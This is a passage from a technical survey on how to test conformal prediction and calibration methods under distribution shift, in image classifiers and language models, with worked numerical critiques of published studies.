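| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
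| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because networks misclassify them | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| FMOW, satellite images | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

The correction helps when the network's confidence drops on images it gets wrong. It overcorrects on satellite images, where most of the original coverage was intact. On ImageNet-A, the prediction sets grow several times larger but still miss most of the true labels, presumably because the network often assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

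The second version did much better on synthetic shifts. Under the most severe contrast corruption, it raised coverage from 9% to 87%. A tester who used only ImageNet-C would therefore overestimate how well the method works.

In another test, Kasa and colleagues gradually increased the severity while switching between corruptions. The second version averaged 88% coverage with 22 labels per set. The best methods that see the true label after every prediction reached 90%, but with more than 100 labels per set. Without true labels, coverage was still 20 points off target in the worst run of 128 images.

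### Using labelled cases from the new population

A hospital that can label a few hundred new cases can calibrate on them directly and restore its 90% coverage. Zhou and colleagues instead split such cases in two. They train an audit model on one part to predict whether the original model's best guess is right, and calibrate on the other part.

With two labels, the audit model's output replaces the original probabilities. If the original model predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives this prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for "tumour" and 30% for "no tumour". The conformal scores then use these probabilities, so cases where the original model is unreliable tend to get larger prediction sets.

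This method and its competitors all calibrate on the new population and therefore reach 90% overall coverage, so Zhou and colleagues compare coverage on the hard cases. In one test, 90% of the tissue images came from the hospital where the original model was trained and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal prediction undercovered the unreliable cases, while the audited versions covered more of them with sets of similar overall size. Retraining the model on the new cases gave larger sets that did little to distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

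A different version sets thresholds for groups with different predicted reliability. Its guarantee for the truly hard group is

1 − α − (1 + α) × P(case in the wrong group) / P(case in the hard group).

If 20% of cases are hard and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the coverage guarantee at α = 0.1 is 90 − 1.1 × 10 = 79%. If only 10% of cases are hard, the guarantee falls to 68% with the same error. A good audit model therefore matters most when the hard group is small, but the model then has few hard cases to learn from.

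In these experiments, the training, calibration and test cases come from the same mixture of old and new data, so the results don't show what happens if the population changes again. One could test that by keeping the audit model and thresholds fixed and using images from a third hospital.

### Adjusting probabilities on perturbed data

A developer with no data from the new population can imitate a shift during calibration. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add Gaussian noise to held-out images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy falls in even steps from its level on clean images to chance. They then fit an ordinary correction, such as temperature scaling, to all the noisy images together.

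A single temperature has trouble calibrating a model across a wide range of shifts. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 95% confidence on clean images and is right 90% of the time. On noisy images, it has 80% confidence but is right only 55% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers these confidences to 81% and 67%, which leaves the model underconfident on clean images and still overconfident on noisy ones. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, could map 95% to 90% and 80% to 55%. But this mapping works for another shift only if 80% confidence corresponds to roughly the same accuracy there.

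On clean ImageNet photographs, Tomani and colleagues' experiments found that temperature scaling fitted to noisy images left networks about as badly calibrated as no correction did, while isotonic regression's calibration barely worsened. For one network, fitting to noisy images reduced isotonic regression's average expected calibration error (ECE) over the ImageNet test corruptions from 14.2 to 3.7 points, but left temperature scaling's at about 5. For another network, it raised temperature scaling's average ECE from 4.5 to 9.3 points. Tomani and colleagues therefore overstate the method's benefit when they describe it as better for all architectures.

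The tests avoid circularity better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Tomani and colleagues fitted the correction to images with added noise and tested it on very different changes: rotations, shears, shifts and zooms. On ImageNet, the test corruptions leave out Gaussian noise but include three other kinds of noise. They also found improvements for every correction on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects from unusual angles and on unusual backgrounds.

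Salvador and colleagues use pixelation instead of noise. They make five pixelated copies of the calibration set at increasing severities and fit a temperature to each copy and to the clean set. For new, unlabelled images, they compute the model's average top confidence and use the temperature from whichever of the six sets has the closest average. About 100 unlabelled images are enough. A simpler version pools all six sets and fits one temperature.

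Both versions had lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on average over the held-out corruptions, especially on severe ones. Results on natural shifts varied. On ImageNet-Sketch, ECE was 16.1 points with ordinary temperature scaling, 10.7 with the matched temperature and 15.9 with the pooled one. On the version of ImageNet-V2 closest to the original photographs, matching made little difference (4.4 against 4.8). On Office-Home, where models had to transfer between art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, matching was slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling (14.3 against 13.9).

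Calibrated selective classification trains a second network to reject cases where the model's probabilities are likely to be wrong. This network learns from training examples perturbed to imitate unfamiliar data, so testing its rejection rule on the same perturbations would be circular too. As with any method that abstains, the tester should also report the share of cases the method accepts.

These methods are meant to calibrate probabilities, so they don't guarantee coverage. A developer could easily extend them to conformal prediction by storing one threshold per severity and choosing between them by average confidence. But two datasets can have the same average confidence and very different scores for the true labels.

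### Confidence from the effect of perturbations

Some methods change the input slightly and treat a prediction as reliable if it stays the same. The gradient-based method for language models described earlier does something similar with hidden states. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested when such checks improve on the model's top probability alone. They applied six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression) and combined how often the predicted label stayed the same with how much the confidence changed.

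On clean data, the consistency score was worse than the top probability at detecting errors in every family of models. For 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a change to the image moves the logits by a vector Δ. The predicted label can change only if

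margin ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

because the winning logit has to fall, or another has to rise, by enough to close the gap. If a label leads by 5 and the change moves each logit by at most 1, the prediction can't flip. Stable predictions are therefore mostly those with a large margin, and the margin is already known from the original image. Consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same margin move by different amounts. On clean images they hardly did. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

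This changes when the shift makes the confidence itself unreliable. On small photographs with noise corruptions, consistency detected errors better than the margin did. It also detected images altered by an attacker to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.37 for the top probability. The value below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident on the attacked images. However, the benefit under noise did not carry over to kinds of shift absent from training. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it, though with far fewer successful attacks.

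The choice of perturbations also needs checking. Rotating the retinal images by two degrees changed none of them, because they were only 28 pixels wide. The predictions therefore stayed the same, which was no evidence that they were reliable.

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify predictions. They measure √2‖Δ‖ on unlabelled calibration images, take the largest value over the six changes for each image, and use these maxima to set a conformal threshold. If a new image's margin exceeds the threshold, they certify its prediction as stable. The chance that a prediction is certified and still flips is at most a level chosen in advance, and this bound held in all 84 runs. But the guarantee covers only these six changes on exchangeable images, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

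### Holding out whole families

Testing a method on a corruption not used in its development is a weak safeguard if a similar one was used. The tester can instead have the developer tune the method on three of the four ImageNet-C corruption families, then measure coverage on the fourth. Holding out each family in turn takes four rounds of tuning, which usually requires little compute if only a threshold or temperature changes.

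Salvador and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing pixelation from the test. They also repeated the experiment with other corruptions in its place to check that the choice didn't matter much. But they still tested on local stretching, which belongs to the same digital family as pixelation.

They also removed changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, because the networks had been trained on images with random changes of these kinds. The same problem affected the shifted CIFAR-10 photographs discussed earlier. The tester should therefore list every alteration used in training, in calibration and in the method itself, and report results on those alterations separately. For a large pretrained model, the training data may be secret or too big to search. A newly designed corruption is then safer than a well-known benchmark, although similar images may still occur in the training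 data.

Choosing settings by looking at test results can cause the same problem. Kasa and colleagues compared several quantiles of entropy on datasets including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and found that the 90% quantile worked well. They also used the true labels to examine which power of u would have been best on various datasets. The method needs no labels, but its settings may suit these datasets better than others. Choosing the settings on one group of shifts and reporting results on another avoids this.

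### Breaking the assumption on purpose

Suppose the hospital starts sending every patient home a day earlier, but its age mix stays the same. The inputs haven't changed, so all the weights in weighted conformal prediction are 1 and the method gives the same interval as before. If the original predictions were right on average, coverage falls from 90% to about 85% with or without weighting.

If half the patients are also over 65, ordinary intervals cover about 79% and weighted ones about 88%. The weighting corrects for the change in age but not for the new policy. A tester who ran only the combined shift might conclude that the method handles concept shift fairly well, so testing each change separately first is important.

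| Method | Shift that suits it | Shift that breaks its assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Reselected cases with known weights | Changed answers, or inputs absent from the calibration set |
| Weighting by domain | New mixtures of known domains | A domain left out of calibration |
| Entropy correction | Corruptions that make the model unsure | Images on which it is confidently wrong |
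| Audited conformal prediction | More cases from the labelled population | A later change, or another hospital |
| Tuning on noisy or pixelated images | Related corruptions | Unrelated corruptions, or a shift in which the same confidence means a different accuracy |
| Consistency under small changes | Noise and simple attacks | Other corruption families, or an attacker who knows the check |

A method that fails outside its assumption can still be useful. If the hospital expects only its age mix to change, weighted conformal prediction may be the right method. The staff can use the failure to identify which changes they have to watch for by other means.

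### The cost in width on clean data

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution and a developer calibrates on data with doubled noise. The 90% interval grows from ±1.645 to ±3.29, which gives 90% coverage under doubled noise, 99.9% on clean data, and 73% if the noise triples. Ordinary conformal prediction on clean data would give the same interval at a nominal coverage of 99.9%. Calibrating on the noisier data has therefore doubled the width of every interval without making the method any better at recognising a shift.

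A fair comparison includes an ordinary method whose prediction sets have the same average width on clean data as the new method's. The tester raises the ordinary method's nominal coverage until the widths match, then applies the shift to both. If the new method still has higher coverage, the tester should also compare widths under the shift. A method whose sets widen only on shifted data can still have an advantage after this matching, but its sets may have become too large to use.

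For probability calibration, the equivalent drawback is a higher ECE on clean data, and the increase can be substantial, as with temperature scaling fitted to noisy images. Salvador and colleagues found a smaller trade-off when they pooled their pixelated sets, which improved calibration under severe corruptions but worsened it under mild ones. Matching the temperature to the new data avoided most of this problem.

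## Testing language models

A language model usually outputs text, so a tester first has to decide which outputs count as covered. Researchers use a different definition for each of these kinds of output:

| Output | Covered if | Measure of width | A useless way to get high coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of options from a multiple-choice question | The set includes the right option | Number of options | Return every option |
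| A set of answers sampled from the model | The set includes an acceptable answer | Number of different answers | Draw hundreds of answers and keep them all |
| One answer with doubtful claims removed | No false claim remains | Share of claims removed | Remove every claim |

Multiple-choice questions work like image classification, with the options as the labels.

An open-ended question has no fixed list of options, so the tester samples several answers from the model and uses their frequencies as probabilities. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the right answer a score equal to the share of samples with more common answers, plus a random fraction of its own share. Suppose ten samples contain the answer 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. If 15 is right, its score is between 0.5 and 0.8. If the right answer never appears, its score is 1, and a prediction set with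 a threshold below 1 can't contain it. So if the right answer appears among the samples for only 60% of questions, no threshold below 1 can give 90% coverage.

Filtering suits longer answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model receives reference text along with the question. A second model splits each answer into claims, and a scorer rates how reliable each claim is. For each calibration answer, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim is the highest score among the false claims. If an answer has a true claim scoring 0.9, a false one scoring 0.7 and a true one scoring 0.6, that threshold is 0.7, and the filter also removes the true claim at 0.6. The final threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, as in split conformal prediction.

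An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as covered. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of non-empty answers and the coverage among them. If coverage is 90% but 40% of the answers are empty, only 50/60, or 83%, of the remaining answers are free of false claims.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) create a shift by calibrating on questions from one subject and testing on questions from another. They use 10,000 questions in 17 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with six options per question. They test all 17 × 16 = 272 pairs of subjects on each of 16 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

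With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models, more than half the pairs had coverage below 90%.

Lin and colleagues try to correct this with a version of weighted conformal prediction:

1. A small embedding model turns each question into a vector of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar vectors.
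2. A classifier learns to tell the vectors of the calibration subject from those of the new subject. This requires a batch of questions from the new subject, but not their answers.
3. If the classifier gives a calibration question a probability p of belonging to the new subject, its weight is p/(1 − p), multiplied by the ratio of old to new questions.
4. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. The usual formula also includes the weight of the new question, which can be so large that the set has to include every option. Lin and colleagues replace it with the largest calibration weight.

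Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and fewer pairs fell far below 90%. The prediction sets grew modestly. Coverage improved most for the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift instead of enlarging every set.

But enlarging every set would probably produce the same pattern, because the worst pairs have the most misses that larger sets could fix. Step 4 enlarges the sets somewhat, because it reserves part of the total weight for an infinite score. With an effective sample size of 100, this reserve is between 1% and 9%. If it is 5%, the threshold must cover 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the weighted calibration scores. When Lin and colleagues reduced the reserve, the sets shrank and coverage could fall short on strongly shifted pairs. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction at the same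 average set size would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the reserve.

With their default setting, the method responds only to differences between the weights. They say it becomes more cautious when all the weights are low, meaning that no calibration question resembles the new subject, but low weights alone don't have this effect. If each of n calibration questions has a weight of 0.01, the largest weight is also 0.01, and each question counts for 0.01/(0.01n + 0.01) = 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction.

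The weights can also miss differences in difficulty. An easy and a hard question about the same enzyme may have similar embeddings, but the model may give the right option a much lower probability on the hard one.

### Moving from school maths to harder questions

Fayyazi and colleagues designed C-GRPO to train models to reason. The method samples several answers to each training question and uses conformal thresholds to decide when it has enough. In one experiment, they trained and calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured coverage on other questions. The nominal coverage was 88%.

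| Test questions | Measured coverage | Estimated total variation distance | Stated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 0.00 | 87.5% |
| MATH-Algebra | 83.6% | 0.06 | 81.5% |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 76.8% | 0.15 | 72.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.4% | 0.29 | 58.5% |

The lower bound is roughly the nominal coverage minus the total variation distance (TV), as in the bound derived earlier. Fayyazi and colleagues estimate TV from three features: how often the model solves the questions, how much its responses vary in length, and how many words the questions share with the calibration questions.

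These features leave out most of the text, so the TV between them can be much smaller than the TV between the full datasets. The TV between the full datasets is close to 1, because a reader could tell a school problem about apples from a graduate question about quantum mechanics nearly every time. A bound based on it guarantees almost nothing. The TV between the scores would also give a valid bound, but the three features don't determine the scores, so coverage above the stated bounds is not evidence that the theory predicts the loss well. Computing the solve rate also requires the correct answers, and a tester who has those can measure coverage directly.

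The GPQA-Diamond result is doubtful for other reasons. Fayyazi and colleagues describe test sets of 200 to 400 questions and calibration sets of 200, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. When calibrating on GPQA-Diamond itself, they set a target of 44%. Their rule puts the target five points below the share of questions with at least one correct sample, so that share was about 49%. The model trained on school maths would have needed a correct sample on at least 70.4% of the questions to reach the reported coverage, unless its threshold was 1, which would have given 100% coverage.

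The 11-point drop on MATH-500 is more credible. With 300 test questions, its standard error would be about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

A company that replaces its language model might keep the old filtering threshold, because a new one requires new labels. Chen and colleagues simulate this by setting thresholds on 50 human-annotated examples from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model. For comparison, they also set thresholds on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own answers. The test questions are maths problems, real search queries and requests for short biographies.

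With the GPT-4 threshold, coverage could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on maths. The scorers that kept their coverage were small entailment models, which check whether the reference text supports a claim. But they did so by removing many more true claims, and their advantage wasn't consistent when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other small models.

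The small calibration set makes moderate drops in coverage hard to interpret. With 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, even without shift.

### Graders that shift too

The graders also differed, with people checking the GPT-4 claims and a small language model, GPT-5 nano, checking the test claims. Chen and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones, but even a good grader can cause a large error in measured coverage when an answer contains several claims. Suppose each filtered answer has five claims left, 90% of the answers are free of false claims, and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. An answer with five true claims then passes with probability 0.98⁵ = 90.4%, so measured coverage is about 0.9 × 90.4% = 81%, even though the filter has met its target.

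Grading errors can also hide a real loss of coverage. Suppose true coverage falls from 90% to 75% when the questions move to an unfamiliar subject. The grader always rejects 2% of good answers, but it accepts 10% of bad ones in the old subject and 40% in the new one, which is less familiar to the grader too. Measured coverage is 0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 10 = 89.2% before the shift and 0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 40 = 83.5% after it, so the measured drop is 5.7 points when the true drop is 15.

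Using the same grader before and after the shift solves the problem in the GPT-4 comparison, but in this one the tester also needs people to check a random sample of the grader's decisions in each subject. If the grader rejects a fraction r of good answers and accepts a fraction s of bad ones, true coverage is (measured coverage − s)/(1 − r − s).

### Adding plausible falsehoods

Chen and colleagues also test whether the filter catches false claims that look convincing. They replace 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false statements, called distractors, written by GPT-5 nano. They keep a distractor only if the language model judges that it could have written the statement itself. This probably makes the test harder than one with typical errors.

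Coverage fell sharply as the share of distractors grew. An answer counts as a miss if even one false claim survives the filter, so each distractor adds another chance of a miss. Suppose the filter leaves 90% of answers free of other false claims and independently lets each distractor through 20% of the time. Coverage would then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% with one distractor per answer and 0.9 × 0.8⁵ = 29% with five.

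Adding distractors to the calibration answers raised coverage again, but only if there were enough of them. When 25% of the test claims were distractors, calibrating with 10% distractors left coverage far below target, while calibrating with 25% brought it up to the target. The scorers couldn't separate distractors from true claims, so the filter reached the target mostly by returning many more empty answers.

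### Showing the model other answers

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the text shown with it. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrate four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answers alone. At test time, the model sees the same kind of question with six invented messages in which other models all choose the same wrong option. The question and its options don't change, so the original label is still correct.

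Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. In one of the three runs, 19.8% of the questions lost coverage and 3.2% gained it. The four models shared a very low threshold, and the sets included every option with a probability of at least about 0.04%. The messages could cause a miss only by lowering the right option's probability below that level.

With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when answering alone, but Qwen switched to the peers' answer on about 76% of questions and Gemma on 16%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did little better than the 7B version, with 63% coverage. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage averaged 70%.

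Coverage fell more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models by averaging their probabilities, then looked at the tenth of the questions where the right option was just above the threshold. Coverage on these fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%. Questions near the threshold are the first to lose coverage when probabilities fall. Users can't find this group without the correct answers, but they could identify vulnerable questions in advance by their low reported confidence. Coverage on the tenth of questions with the lowest confidence fell by a similar amount, from 92% to 52%.

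As with the hospital's new discharge policy, weighted conformal prediction can't correct this shift, because the questions haven't changed, so every weight is 1. Counting the messages as part of the input doesn't help, because there are no calibration cases with such messages to give more weight. Calibrating on questions with the same misleading messages restores 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

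The test measures coverage when the peers are unanimously wrong, and the average effect in use depends on how often that occurs. When all the peers chose the right option, coverage rose to about 94%. If peers were unanimously right on 90% of questions and unanimously wrong on 10%, average coverage would be 0.9 × 94.1 + 0.1 × 73.9 = 92%. This is probably optimistic, because real peers tend to be wrong on questions that are also hard for the model. Hu and Su leave varying the number of wrong peers to future work, which would give a curve of coverage against severity.

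### Rewording the question

Different users ask the same question in different words, so rewording is an obvious shift to test. Lin and colleagues name it as future work, and Chen and colleagues mention phrasing as a possible cause of shift but don't test it separately.

Rewording a question can change its right answer. The answer to "How many US presidents were born in Ohio?" is seven. The answer to "How many US presidents came from Ohio?" could be eight, because William Henry Harrison was born in Virginia but lived in Ohio when he won the election. If 3% of the rewordings change the answer, measured coverage could drop by up to three percentage points even if the model answers every question correctly.

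Rewording can also make a question easier, for example by replacing a technical term with its definition. A tester should have people check that each new version has the same answer and gives no extra hints, then compare coverage on the original and reworded versions. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is safer, unless an option refers to the others, as "both A and B" does.

### Unknown training data

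Developers rarely publish the full training data of a language model, so a tester can't be sure which questions are new to the model. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that this will make uncertainty harder to test, as will the speed at which models learn to answer difficult benchmarks. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

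If the model has memorised the test questions, coverage will look better than it is. Memorised calibration questions also make the threshold too strict for new questions. Suppose a third of the calibration questions were in the training data and the model always gives their right answers a high probability. A threshold that covers 90% of the whole calibration set then covers only 85% of the new questions in it. Coverage would also be 85% on new test questions of exactly the same kind, and a tester might wrongly blame the shortfall on a change of subject.

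Questions written after the model was trained reduce this risk. For maths problems, the tester can also change the numbers and recompute the answer, although the model may still have learned the method from the original.

### Making a model unsure about easy questions

Hager and colleagues propose a way to study uncertainty without hard questions. They start with a model that answers easy questions correctly and confidently, then damage it so that it becomes unsure about them. One version applies dropout to the model's attention layers. The other makes the model unlearn 11,679 easy science questions by changing its weights to increase its error on them.

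Hager and colleagues then train a probe, a single linear layer that estimates from the model's hidden state whether its answer is right. They train it on the damaged model's answers to 1,000 easy questions, half about science and half about common sense. They choose the amount of damage that makes the probe's predictions on easy questions vary most, so they need no hard questions for either the training or this choice. They then attach the probe to the undamaged model and test it on hard questions.

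They test three models on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with one probe that reads the hidden state before the answer and one that reads it afterwards. The dropout probe had a better Brier score than a probe trained on the undamaged model in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the unlearning probe did in 10.

Much of the gain came from reduced overconfidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. For the probe that reads the state after the answer, dropout lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 55 to 18 points and the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227. But giving every answer a 24.7% chance of being right would score 0.186. That constant forecast requires the model's accuracy, which the probe isn't given, but the comparison shows how little information the probe provides about individual questions. For all three models, even the best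 probe on GPQA-Diamond did worse than a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. The probes also didn't consistently get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. AUROC fell in half of the 12 comparisons with dropout and in eight with unlearning.

With dropout, the Llama probe was less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, so dropout did more than lower its confidence uniformly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than ECE, so the published figures put bounds on the probe's average confidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the model was right 92.9% of the time and the dropout probe's ECE was 19.9 points, so its average confidence was at least 73%. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set, it was at most 43%, although the probe was poor at separating right from wrong answers within that set. The result didn't carry over to Gemma-3-12B,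 where the dropout probe's ECE on GPQA-Diamond was still 53 points, compared with 61 without dropout.

The dropout probe's caution made it less well calibrated on easy questions. For Llama, its ECE on ARC-Easy was 19.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary probe and 6.6 for the unlearning probe. Hager and colleagues say that a probe trained on a damaged model matches or beats the ordinary probe on easy questions in every setting. By Brier score, this is true of the better of the dropout and unlearning probes, but which one is better varies between models, and a user would have to choose in advance.

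These experiments measure probability calibration and ranking, but a tester could also use the damaged model for a coverage test. The tester would set a conformal threshold on the original model's answers to easy multiple-choice questions, then apply it to the same model with dropout switched on. The labels would stay correct because the questions don't change, and the dropout rate would set the severity of the shift. Measuring coverage on a small labelled set of hard questions would show whether harder questions reduce coverage about as much as dropout does.

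## Checking a synthetic shift against real change

By giving more weight to older patients in the hospital's own records, a tester predicted that coverage would fall to 82.5% after the nearby clinic closed. Whether this was a good prediction depends on what happens to real patients. A synthetic shift can match a real one in three ways:

- Appearance: the altered data look like the new data.
- Coverage gap: both shifts lower coverage by about the same amount.
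- Order of methods: the methods that keep the most coverage under the synthetic shift also keep the most under the real one.

A developer choosing between two methods needs only their ranking to carry over from the synthetic shift to real change, but a ward manager planning beds also needs the size of the gap to carry over. A synthetic shift can match real change in one way but not in others, so each kind of match needs its own evidence.

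### Why appearance is a poor guide

ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs for ImageNet, collected as nearly as possible in the same way as the original. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) set conformal thresholds on half of the original validation photographs, with a nominal coverage of 90%. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, coverage was 80.9% both on ImageNet-V2 and on the original photographs with their brightness changed at the fourth of ImageNet-C's five severities. Most people would notice the change in brightness, but they probably couldn't tell an ImageNet-V2 photograph from an original one.

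Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, found something similar with aerial photographs. Their models estimate how many pixels in a photograph show buildings. They trained them on Austin and Chicago and tested them on West Tyrol, a rural part of Austria, and on Vienna and Kitsap County. Coverage in the three places followed no clear pattern, although they had thought the shift might be smaller for Vienna, which is also a city, or for Kitsap County, which is also in the United States.

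### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

The largest comparisons of synthetic and natural shifts measure accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They argue that accuracy after a shift is a misleading measure of robustness, because networks that do better on the original photographs usually do better on the new ones too. For example, a network that falls from 90% to 76% is still more accurate than one that falls from 80% to 75%, although it lost 14 points and the other lost only 5.

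Their measure, effective robustness, takes this into account. They plot the accuracy of 78 ordinary networks on the original photographs against their accuracy on the shifted ones, and fit a line β on a logit scale. The effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on original data).

Suppose the line gives 63% on ImageNet-V2 for networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet. A network with 76% on ImageNet and 65% on ImageNet-V2 then has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

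For ImageNet-V2, the line fits the ordinary networks almost perfectly. Among the other networks, which had special training or more data, effective robustness under image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. So a network that handles images with fog and noise unusually well is only slightly more likely to do unusually well on new photographs.

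However, the networks had little effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 to predict. Even the best of the more accurate networks were only about two points above the line, and with 10,000 photographs the standard error of each accuracy is almost half a point. Sampling error would therefore weaken the correlation somewhat.

The results also varied between natural shifts. Training on artificially distorted images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R's artworks and other renditions. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames, but they were less accurate overall, so the ordinary versions still did better on these frames.

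### Choosing corruptions that predict better

*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) examines whether some collections of corruptions predict natural shifts better than others. The study starts with 40 corruptions and measures how much they overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other. Clustering by overlap gives six groups: spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained damage such as noise, colour distortions, and a mixed group.

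Laugros and colleagues then drew thousands of random selections from these groups. For each one, they computed the correlation between the accuracy that networks lost on the selection and the accuracy they lost on five natural test sets. Three properties made a selection more predictive:

- More groups: selections of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six.
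- Better balance: selections of 12 corruptions had a correlation of 0.74 when every group was equally represented and 0.68 when the imbalance was greatest.
- More corruptions: the correlation reached 0.75 with three corruptions from each of the six groups.

The standard collections, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. The new selections had their largest advantage on ImageNet-R, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with at most 0.57 for the standard collections. On ImageNet-V2, the standard collections did better, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

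These correlations measure something different from the much lower 0.24 found by Taori and colleagues. Laugros and colleagues use the raw loss of accuracy, which doesn't remove the effect of a network being better in general. Suppose one network loses 30 points under corruption and 12 on new photographs, and a better one loses 25 and 10. Both losses are smaller for the better network, so they correlate even if both networks lie exactly on Taori and colleagues' line. Laugros and colleagues checked that their networks had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger one trained on extra data.

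A tester who reports average coverage over many corruptions can still balance the types of corruption in the average, since an average over six kinds of noise and one blur mostly measures coverage under noise.

### Learning from synthetic shifts to predict real accuracy

Researchers can also use synthetic shifts to fit a formula that predicts a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled photographs. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tried this with 12 networks in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). Their best method uses the difference of confidences, the network's average top probability on the original photographs minus its average on the new ones. If average confidence falls from 85% to 75%, the difference is 10 points. They used corrupted photographs to fit a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy from this difference, then applied the line to natural shifts.

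| Prediction method | Average error on natural shifts |
|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 23 points |
| Assume accuracy equals average confidence | 9.2 points |
| Subtract the difference of confidences from the old accuracy | 7.2 points |
| Use the line fitted to corrupted photographs | 5.0 points |

Fitting the line on corrupted photographs reduced the error from 7.2 to 5.0 points, so the synthetic shifts provided information about real ones. But the method failed on ImageNet-A's deliberately difficult photographs, where the average error was 39 points, or 29 when Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on other natural shifts.

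The ranking of prediction methods on synthetic shifts did not hold on natural ones. A method based on the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of representations, tied for first place with the difference of confidences on corruptions held out from fitting, each with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, the Fréchet method did worse than assuming that accuracy equals average confidence. A tester with only synthetic data would have had no reason to prefer either of the two leading methods.

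### From accuracy to coverage

None of these three studies measured coverage. Two shifts that reduce accuracy equally can have very different effects on coverage, because one may leave the true label second in the network's ranking while the other pushes it far down. But if coverage for a given network and method depends mainly on accuracy, a tester can predict coverage under a real shift from the coverage measured under a synthetic shift that reduces accuracy by the same amount.

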